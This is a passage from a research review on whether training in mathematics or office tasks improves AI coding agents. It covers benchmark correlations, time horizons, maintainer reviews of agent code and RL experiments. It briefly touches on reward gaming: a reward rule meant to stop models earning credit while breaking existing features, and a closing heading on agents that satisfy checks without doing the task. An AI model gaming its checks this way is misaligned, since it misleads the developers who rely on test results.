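If work in a repository depends so much on habits of acting, training on other tasks that require action might help more than training on mathematics. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, tested this in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a much larger model than those in most of the other experiments, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages, none of which was software engineering. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful sessions by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then used RL on the same tasks.

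After training, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more of the 731 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. The model also ran a formal test in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro sessions, up from 37.5%. Its changes added 112 lines on average instead of 416, and it looked up the same information less often. One task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, required calculating the share of clicks that led to a view of an online store. The original model divided clicks by store views and got rates above 100%, while the trained model worked out the order of events and divided store views by clicks. Checking assumptions against the evidence is equally useful when working with someone else's code.

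The model learned some of these habits from Kimi K2.6, a capable agent, and imitating it may account for much of the improvement. Mehta and colleagues did not test the SFT and RL stages separately, and they ran the full training only once, so another run might give a larger or smaller gain.

A study at Meta found that agent training can also reduce other skills. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models based on Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments at a time and tested them in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory. In early experiments, performance in the unseen environments fell as performance in the training environment rose.

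The harm did not depend mainly on how similar the environments looked. Training on the box puzzle prepared a model for the laboratory better than training in the household did, even though the household and the laboratory involve similar actions. Models kept more of their other skills after training in environments that gave them a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. With only four environments, many other differences could explain this, so the researchers added irrelevant details to the descriptions in the training environments without changing the tasks. Performance in the other environments improved, which is firmer evidence that sorting through information matters. Reasoning step by step during training also helped to preserve other skills, even where it did not help in the training environment.

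Mathematics problems require long plans but rarely contain irrelevant information, whereas most files in a repository have nothing to do with the bug being fixed. If the Meta findings hold for software, problems with irrelevant material added might prepare coding agents better than contest problems without it.

The two studies' results may differ because one used a broader range of training tasks. The office tasks covered 27 categories and often combined several tools, while the Meta models practised in a single environment. The models also differed greatly in size, and the Surge AI team used a form of training that changes relatively little of the model, which tends to preserve existing skills.

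### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Larger models seem to suffer less from narrow training. Huan and colleagues compared two sizes of S1.1, a released model trained by SFT on reasoning examples. On tasks that need little reasoning, their index was −166% for the 7-billion-parameter version and −37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. On other reasoning tasks, it rose from −25% to 13%. In a second pair of models, OpenThinker2, the larger model was again harmed less but did not benefit more. A frontier model may therefore lose less from training in mathematics than Qwen3-14B did under SFT, without gaining more from it.

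A model's ability before the training matters at least as much as its size. Many of the largest gains came from base models that had not learned to present an answer or work through a problem in steps. Frontier models already have these skills, so they can't gain them from more mathematics. The office-work result has a similar limit. The Surge AI model started at 20.5% on SWE-Bench Pro and ran tests in barely a third of its sessions, whereas Claude Opus 5 scores 79.2% and presumably has fewer basic habits like testing left to learn.

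Frontier developers also train directly on code and agentic tasks, so they need to know whether an extra hour of computing improves an agent more when used for mathematics or for software. None of these experiments compared the two for repository work. The NVIDIA results on short programs suggest that an early stage of mathematics training can be worthwhile even when training on code follows, but the advantage could shrink as the supply of good coding tasks grows.

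The RL experiments also don't directly test OpenAI's 2025 claim, because they used mathematics problems with final answers that a program could check. Training on graded written proofs might instill different habits, such as looking for gaps in an argument even when its conclusion is right. Those habits are closer to what a maintainer wants from a programmer, but the published work on graded proofs, including DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's, measured success mainly in mathematics and did not isolate the effect of proof training on a coding agent.

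## Whether models that score higher in mathematics also score higher in coding

Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks usually do well on coding benchmarks too. Scores are available for hundreds of models, including the strongest, whereas most controlled training experiments have used small models. However, the scores alone don't show whether one skill produces the other.

### Rank correlations and release dates

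Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks by their rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are exact opposites, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's places on the two tests. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in mathematics and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in coding, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

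Epoch sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One paragraph of Epoch's page reverses these figures, but the page's summary and Epoch's newsletter both give the higher figure for the same category. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as on one in the same category. However, the 0.68 figure covers all pairs of categories, not just mathematics and coding.

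Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With so few, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Release dates are a bigger problem. Suppose there are three generations of three models each. Every model beats all the older generations on both tests, but within each generation the best model in mathematics is the worst in coding and vice versa. The rank correlation within each generation is −1. Across all nine models, the squared differences in rank add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 24)/(9 × 80), or 0.8. Someone who saw only this figure would conclude that models better at mathematics are also better at coding, but a buyer choosing among current models would find the opposite.

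In its newsletter, Epoch attributes some high correlations between benchmarks partly to the wide range of models compared. These include benchmarks on which current models still differ, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

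Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes most of this effect. The next table compares models from late 2025, using scores from Epoch AI's pages *GPT-5.2* and *Claude Opus 4.5*. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers. A dash means the pages give no score.

| Model | Released | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tier 4 | SWE-bench Verified |
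|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 78% | 2% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91% | – | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 86% | 5% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 32% | 74% |

GPT-5.2 solved about six times as many Tier 4 mathematics problems as Claude Opus 4.5 but scored 3 points lower on about 500 repository tasks. The coding gap could be chance, but GPT-5.2's large lead in mathematics did not bring a similar lead in coding. Gemini 3 Pro also beat Opus 4.5 in mathematics and trailed it in coding. Among Anthropic's models, the stronger one did better in both mathematics and coding.

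### One strong component and one weak one

Burnham looked for such differences across many benchmarks at once in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. He used principal component analysis, which summarizes a large table of scores with a few numbers per model. A table with only two tests shows how the method works.

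| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Total | Mathematics minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 35 | 60 | −10 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 60 | +10 |
| C | 65 | 75 | 140 | −10 |
| D | 75 | 65 | 140 | +10 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here that sum is proportional to the total of the two scores, with a weight of about 0.71 on each test. The next component must be perpendicular to the first, which leaves mathematics minus coding, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. Each total is 40 points above or below the average total, and each difference is 10 points above or below the average difference. Variance is proportional to the squares of these distances, 1,600 and 100, so the total accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. One number per model therefore describes the table almost completely,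 and the other 6% shows which models do relatively better in mathematics.

In Burnham's data, the largest component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, at 0.29 for Aider polyglot (a code-editing test), 0.28 for OTIS Mock AIME, 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores high on it tends to be good at both mathematics and code.

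The component probably looks stronger than it is, because the models again came from different years and because Burnham filled in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models that score similarly on some tests also score similarly on others.

The next component was much weaker. It was borderline statistically significant when Burnham compared it with the components of random data of the same shape, and later components looked like noise. Its largest positive weights were on The Agent Company (0.42), where a model does jobs in a simulated company; OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), where it operates a desktop computer; and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33), where it builds factories in a video game. Its negative weights were on two tests of visual understanding (−0.35 and −0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26).

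Burnham thought of the pattern as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw the same list said, "it's Claude". Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on the component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5 and o4-mini.

The component mostly separates working through a long task on a computer from answering a hard question. It is sometimes taken as a contrast between mathematics and coding, but the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified does not have one of the seven largest weights. The distinction is still relevant to agentic software engineering, which requires taking many actions, and it fits the training experiments in which extra mathematical reasoning made a coding agent act less.

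### Two explanations for the same scores

Burnham offers two explanations for the large component. In what he calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

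Training an AI system on one task has sometimes produced a narrow ability and sometimes a broad one. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and this was enough for them to beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

Correlations between mathematics and coding scores can't show which explanation is right. If a new model gains 10 points in each, one improvement may have produced both gains, or one team may have spent the year on mathematics while another worked on code. The scores would be the same in both cases. If all the large developers divide their budgets in roughly the same way, their models' scores will line up along a single component even if separate work produced the gains.

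If a developer concentrated on one skill and neglected another, the neglected skill would improve just as fast in a deep world but more slowly in a contingent one. Claude comes close to being such a case, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, but the component itself is weak, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how little effort it put into mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 86% on the mock AIME, so its mathematics had improved too.

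Developers spend heavily on specialised training environments for particular industries, which might be stronger evidence against broad transfer between fields. If training in one field improved all the others, developers would have less reason to buy environments for each. But a developer might buy many kinds of environment and find that each one helps in every field.

Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that no model could have trained on, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. In a contingent world they should not, because no developer would have worked on that skill. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of test. Experiments that train a model on a single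 subject are a more direct test, but researchers outside the large companies can rarely run them on the best models.

OpenAI could still be right that it has a reusable method in a contingent world, but the method would help coding agents only after someone paid to apply it to them. Burnham expects capabilities in such a world to keep improving broadly as long as investment keeps growing, with little extra help from generalisation.

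### From one ability to four

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of one general ability into a formula. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If *D* is 150 and *α* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 73%. The fitting procedure estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The index correlates strongly with most individual benchmarks, with a median of 0.90, but this is to be expected because those benchmarks are its inputs.

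In September 2026, researchers published a version with four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own positive weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers based each ability's name on the benchmarks that depended on it most purely. For "Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning", these included FrontierMath and questions on chemistry, biology and other sciences. For "Agentic Capabilities", they included SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, a test built on freelance work. When the researchers held back individual scores, this version predicted them much better than the single-ability version did.

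That supports the view that a single number leaves out a real difference between advanced mathematics and repository work, but the data are very sparse. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and a typical model has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the fitting procedure found different sets of abilities. They began to agree only after the researchers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs reached another solution, though they found the same four abilities and disagreed only about the human groups and 18 older or smaller models.

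A more serious limitation is that the data include people as well as models. The four abilities are therefore separated partly by differences between humans and AI, which have no bearing on whether a model that is better at mathematics is also better at code. The science ability also rewards wide factual knowledge. Every model since 2023 has scored higher on it than the human groups, including domain experts, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro solved no Tier 4 problems in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1*, which lists scores from mid-2025. Abilities on separate axes can also rise together for years, for either of Burnham's reasons.

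Another analysis of Epoch's data divided the benchmarks differently, grouping 27 of them by how similarly models performed on them. FrontierMath was in a group with several hard programming tests, SWE-bench Verified was in one with command-line work, office tasks and chess puzzles, and contest mathematics was in a third with science questions. The analyst described FrontierMath's group as leftovers, made up of recent benchmarks that older models fail. The groups may reflect difficulty and age as much as subject.

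### Time horizons outside software

Comparing growth rates can show whether abilities have advanced at the same pace, which correlations and components don't measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), published the week before the medals, estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks without rerunning most of the tests. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed a typical slope for the curve and found the horizon that would produce that score.

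Models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on contest mathematics, science questions, short programs and METR's own software tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. The horizon on the mock AIME was among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months. Horizons on tasks using a computer's screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. With a doubling time of four months, a 50-fold gap means computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

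Mathematics and software had therefore advanced at similar rates before the medals. Either of Burnham's explanations would account for this. Progress in one area does not automatically carry over to another, as self-driving shows, although self-driving cars use a different kind of system from a language model.

The figures are rough because METR had no measured human times for the mock AIME. The researcher instead estimated how long a good contestant should spend on each question, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. METR also warned that benchmarks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through RL. Similar growth across benchmarks may partly reflect the kind of task that people turn into benchmarks.

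In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its current page on the measure, METR still describes similar exponential trends in other domains and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. But even within software, small differences in horizon mean little because the estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

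### How Claude caught up in mathematics

Epoch can also compute its index for a single subject. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics or software scores alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a higher overall score. Epoch scales all these indices to rise at the same pace, so they can't show which subject has advanced faster, but they can show when a model family's score in one subject moves from below its overall score to above it.

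Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) confirmed the older pattern for most generations of Claude. Recent models kept their advantage in software, but the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, a smaller gap than in earlier models.

The change is easier to see in models of similar general ability. The table below pairs models by their general index, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5's Tier 4 score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The other Tier 4 scores come from Epoch's pages on individual models, including *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Opus 4.7* and *Claude Opus 4.8*.

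| OpenAI model | General index | Tier 4 | Anthropic model | General index | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 20% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 46% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 59% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 78% | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 88% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems. If so, Claude went from six problems behind to eight behind, then one behind, then four ahead. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, so the change took less than seven months.

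If one ability determined every score, models with the same general index should always have had about the same mathematics scores. The early gap and its rapid disappearance are more consistent with Anthropic deciding to work harder on mathematics. The scores can't confirm this because they contain no information about training and because OpenAI's Pro models use extra test-time compute.

Two models released in April 2026 differed widely in mathematics but scored about the same in coding. GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of the Tier 4 problems, while Claude Opus 4.7, released a week earlier, solved 32%. On the software benchmark APEX-SWE, GPT-5.5 scored 40.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) by Mercor, the company that makes the benchmark.

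Yet some upgrades improved both mathematics and coding scores. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released six weeks apart, the Tier 4 score rose from 32% to 56%, and the score on MirrorCode, another software benchmark, rose from 31% to 66%. Fable 5 then took the lead in both subjects. Besides its Tier 4 result, it scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE, 20 points above Opus 4.8. Its results on Epoch's index were also balanced, with The Decoder reporting 161 both for software alone and overall. Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, was still slightly stronger in software, with 161 for software and 159 overall.

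Fable 5's lead on the general index was less than a point, well within the margin of error. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on other tests, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused for safety reasons, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Some of its apparent breadth may therefore depend on Opus 4.8's answers.

By September 2026 the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to tell apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equally on both its general index and its coding-agent index. FrontierMath could no longer separate them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and the best score on Epoch's pages has since reached 100%. When every leading model solves nearly all the problems, their ranking in mathematics depends on one or two answers,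 so its correlation with their ranking in coding will fall even if the two skills are as closely related as before.

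## What limits coding agents: verification, judgement or finishing the work

Benchmark scores show how often coding agents fail, but not why. An agent may fail because nobody can easily tell good work from bad, because it makes poor choices where no rule determines the right one, or because it stops when a nearly complete job still has one unmet requirement. In the 2025 exchange about the Olympiad results, Greenblatt argued that verification was not the main obstacle, while another participant thought poor feedback was probably the bottleneck. Since then, researchers have given agents very large tasks, read the logs of failed runs and asked maintainers to review the agents' code.

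### Work that an agent can check for itself

In the April 2026 Redwood Research post on very large software tasks, Greenblatt sorted tasks by who can check the result. On some, the agent can check its own work as it goes, for example by running its copy of an existing program alongside the original and comparing their output. On others, the developer can score the result for training or evaluation, but the agent has no easy way to check it while working. A third group is hard for anyone to check, such as designing code that will still be easy to change in five years. He thinks performance drops sharply when the agent can't check its own work, and drops much less from there when the developer can't check it either.

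He argues that easy checking helps both in training, where developers can use the check as a reward, and during the job, where the agent can use it to correct its work. The agent writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats until the budget runs out. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to spoil the whole set. A bad decision then wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test run exposes it. This loop suits well-specified command-line programs. It works less well for distributed systems and software built around difficult algorithms, because small repairs can't fix a poor overall design.

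Greenblatt estimated that the best public models in March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, given a budget similar to the cost of a human doing the work. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's task suite. He had expected a factor of about 4, and now considered even a factor well above 100 plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that agents' time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on these easily checked tasks than on ordinary company work. The estimates are informed guesses based on demonstrations and his own trials, not on a fitted curve.

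For the trials, he wrote a program that coordinates many agents and gave it two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to a large commercial product or beat it in some respects, but had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and later had to remind the agents to keep going, to work on the measures that mattered and to clean up their code. The code quality was low, although he later developed methods that he expected to make most of it acceptable. He did not name the projects, so nobody else can check his assessment.

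The agents did less well where progress depended on choosing what to try. On an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at deciding which ideas deserved more effort. In Greenblatt's attempts to automate safety research, the biggest obstacle was poor judgement. Agents made somewhat bad choices, or considered a result good when it wasn't. He could often compensate by making them do the project more thoroughly, but this also produced a lot of low-value work.

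Greenblatt thinks such judgement is improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities. He suggests this may be because it comes mainly from pre-training or from RL in the same field, and currently transfers poorly between fields. If so, learning to tell good proofs from bad ones would not by itself teach a model to judge code designs. This is his impression from working with agents, and the published experiments on graded proofs have not tested it.

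### How repairing mistakes extends the horizon

A simple calculation shows how self-checking could make such a large difference. Suppose an agent makes 0.1 serious errors for every hour that the work would take a person, and finds and repairs a share *r* of them. If errors occur at random and any unrepaired error ruins the job, the chance of completing a task of *t* human hours is e^(−0.1(1 − *r*)*t*). The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which this equals one half:

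ln 2 / (0.1(1 − *r*)).

The 90% horizon replaces ln 2 with ln(1/0.9).

| Share of errors repaired | 50% horizon | 90% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| 0.9 | 69 hours | 11 hours |
| 0.95 | 139 hours | 21 hours |
| 0.99 | 693 hours | 105 hours |

The agent makes errors equally often in every row, so Greenblatt's factor of 20 would not require better first attempts. Tests would be enough if they let the agent fix 95% of the errors it would otherwise leave in place.

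The formula also explains why he expects progress on such tasks to speed up. Starting from 0.9, *r* must rise by 0.05 to double the horizon, but only by another 0.025 to double it again. If *r* rises steadily, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The horizon would be infinite if *r* reached 1.

In the table, the 90% horizon is always between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon, but Greenblatt expects a much bigger gap. He points out that success varies mostly between tasks, not between attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent repairs 99% of its errors on 60% of tasks and none on the rest, which it can't check. Its 50% horizon is then about 182 hours, or roughly a month of work, but its 90% horizon is less than 3 hours, because a 90% success rate requires it to succeed on many of the tasks it can't check.

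### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI and METR built a benchmark for the kind of work on which this loop should do best. In MirrorCode, an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but cannot read. It can also score its work on the visible tests as often as it likes. An attempt succeeds only if it passes all of the final tests, which number in the hundreds or thousands for each program. On average, about a third of them are hidden from the agent.

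In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) described preliminary results that METR published in April 2026 as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. The clearest case is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The benchmark's developers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or roughly 80 to 680 working hours. On its own suite, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before Opus 4.7, at just under five hours. The difference is in the range that Greenblatt described, although one project can't establish a 50% horizon and the figures are for different models.

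Even the best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command that changes date annotations. The benchmark counts them as failures, though Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that failed attempts usually pass at least 90% of the tests, but that every model still fails on the most complex programs. One attempt ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

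Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in July, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard leaves out the small programs and sets different budgets, so its scores are not comparable with those in the original paper. This probably explains why Epoch AI's pages on individual models list Opus 4.7 at only 31%. The jump to 66% with Opus 4.8 shows that agents were still improving quickly on large tasks that they can check.

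Models may have seen some of MirrorCode's programs during pre-training, since most are open source. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had partly memorised. A bigger limitation for judging software work in general is that the original program settles nearly every question, so the agent never has to decide what to build, and nobody scores how readable its code is.

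### What maintainers find in code that passes

None of the agents' changes in METR's 2025 study was ready to merge. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR staff reviewed 15 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4 of which had passed the maintainers' tests, and noted every kind of fault they found.

| Fault | In the 11 changes that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
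|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that a change's main function worked, but other faults were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed. This evidence is weak because only four changes passed. METR estimated that those four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, a third of the time the tasks originally took, so the agent's work was unfinished but still useful. The two projects had unusually high standards, and the agent ran in a basic harness.

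In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 50%.

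After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The Decoder converts the difference into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests but 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

METR warns against treating this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. But the comparison favoured the agents in one respect, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study.

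The maintainers' scores also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This is weak evidence for Kapoor and his colleagues' "growing chasm", because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when they were released. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes suggest that code quality can improve separately from test performance. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests instead passed them and drew complaints about code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main change was a drop in those complaints.

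GPT-5 passed the tests on almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. It was also strong in mathematics and at the ICPC, so its skill at problems with a definite answer evidently did not carry over to writing code that maintainers like. One model isn't enough to establish how the two skills are related in general.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is a stricter test of quality for newer models. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution gets zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets, weighted by importance. Many criteria concern things a careful programmer would infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user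 reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. Kimi K3 had received full marks on the 2026 Olympiad problems in Deedy Das's unofficial test, so a model can apparently write Olympiad proofs and still do poorly at writing code that maintainers would merge. The gap was much smaller on the previous version of the benchmark, where Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%.

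A score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of the model's everyday work. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's own solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because checking turned up faults in the originals. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in tests that reward what its customers want. But METR and Greenblatt agree with Cognition that models follow detailed specifications very well and have more trouble with what the user left unsaid.

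### Training an agent to finish the job

Some of these faults look like poor judgement but may be failures to finish. Surge AI, whose experiment with office tasks improved a model's software work, tested this directly in October 2026 (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). The study started from Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The model failed 83 of 113 tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark that tests adding new features to existing repositories. But the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failed runs broke none of the tests for existing behaviour.

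In one task, the model had to add a feature with 20 listed requirements to a web framework. It built nearly all of the feature correctly but did not attach two functions to the object that the specification named. It passed 121 of 137 tests, and the other 16 all called the functions on that object. To solve the task, the model needed to reread the specification before stopping, not to have a cleverer idea or better taste.

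The team trained the model with RL on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks, without mathematics or imitation of other models. Hidden checks scored each attempt. The reward was the share of requested checks that the attempt passed, or zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. For example, an attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks received 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke an existing test received zero.

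Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. If a model has a 5% chance of fully solving a task, all eight attempts will fail 66% of the time, and in those cases the model would learn nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. With partial credit, training can still favour the attempt that got furthest. The rule against breaking things stops the model from earning credit for adding new features while breaking old ones.

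| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

All six scores rose, including those on four benchmarks that came out after Surge had collected its training tasks. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems and can take an expert up to 400 hours, far longer than any training task. The model also needed fewer steps (the median on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98), so it did not improve simply by working longer.

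Some of the gains are uncertain. The SWE-Marathon score rose only from one task to five. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the six results are not independent. The trained model was tested only once on each benchmark. Surge also used its own tasks and sells training data of this kind, so it has a reason to want the experiment to succeed. Still, the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If training had made no difference, a gain this large, pooled over the five separate sets of tasks, would occur less than one time in a thousand.

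Mehta and colleagues took tasks that the model had learned to solve during training and compared its runs from before and after. One task required a program to solve equations in two dimensions, with no reference solution to check against. The original model wrongly decided the problem was effectively one-dimensional, then tested its program on data built on the same assumption. The trained model instead chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent test. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompressor with no compressed files to try it on, so it first wrote a compressor.

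These examples connect finishing with verification. Greenblatt sees the sharp drop in performance on tasks with hidden tests, where the developer can check the result but the agent can't. By building its own check, the agent can use the test-and-repair loop on such a task. However, the researchers chose these examples from successes, so the examples don't show how often the trained model does this.

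The experiment also suggests that agents may not need a better grader to improve at careful work. Surge's experts wrote tests for parts of that work, such as keeping old features intact and meeting every stated requirement, so that ordinary RL could teach those parts. But someone has to write the tests, and some qualities are hard to express as tests at all. Surge measured success by the benchmarks' own checks and did not ask maintainers whether they would accept the code.

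### Agents that satisfy the check and not the task

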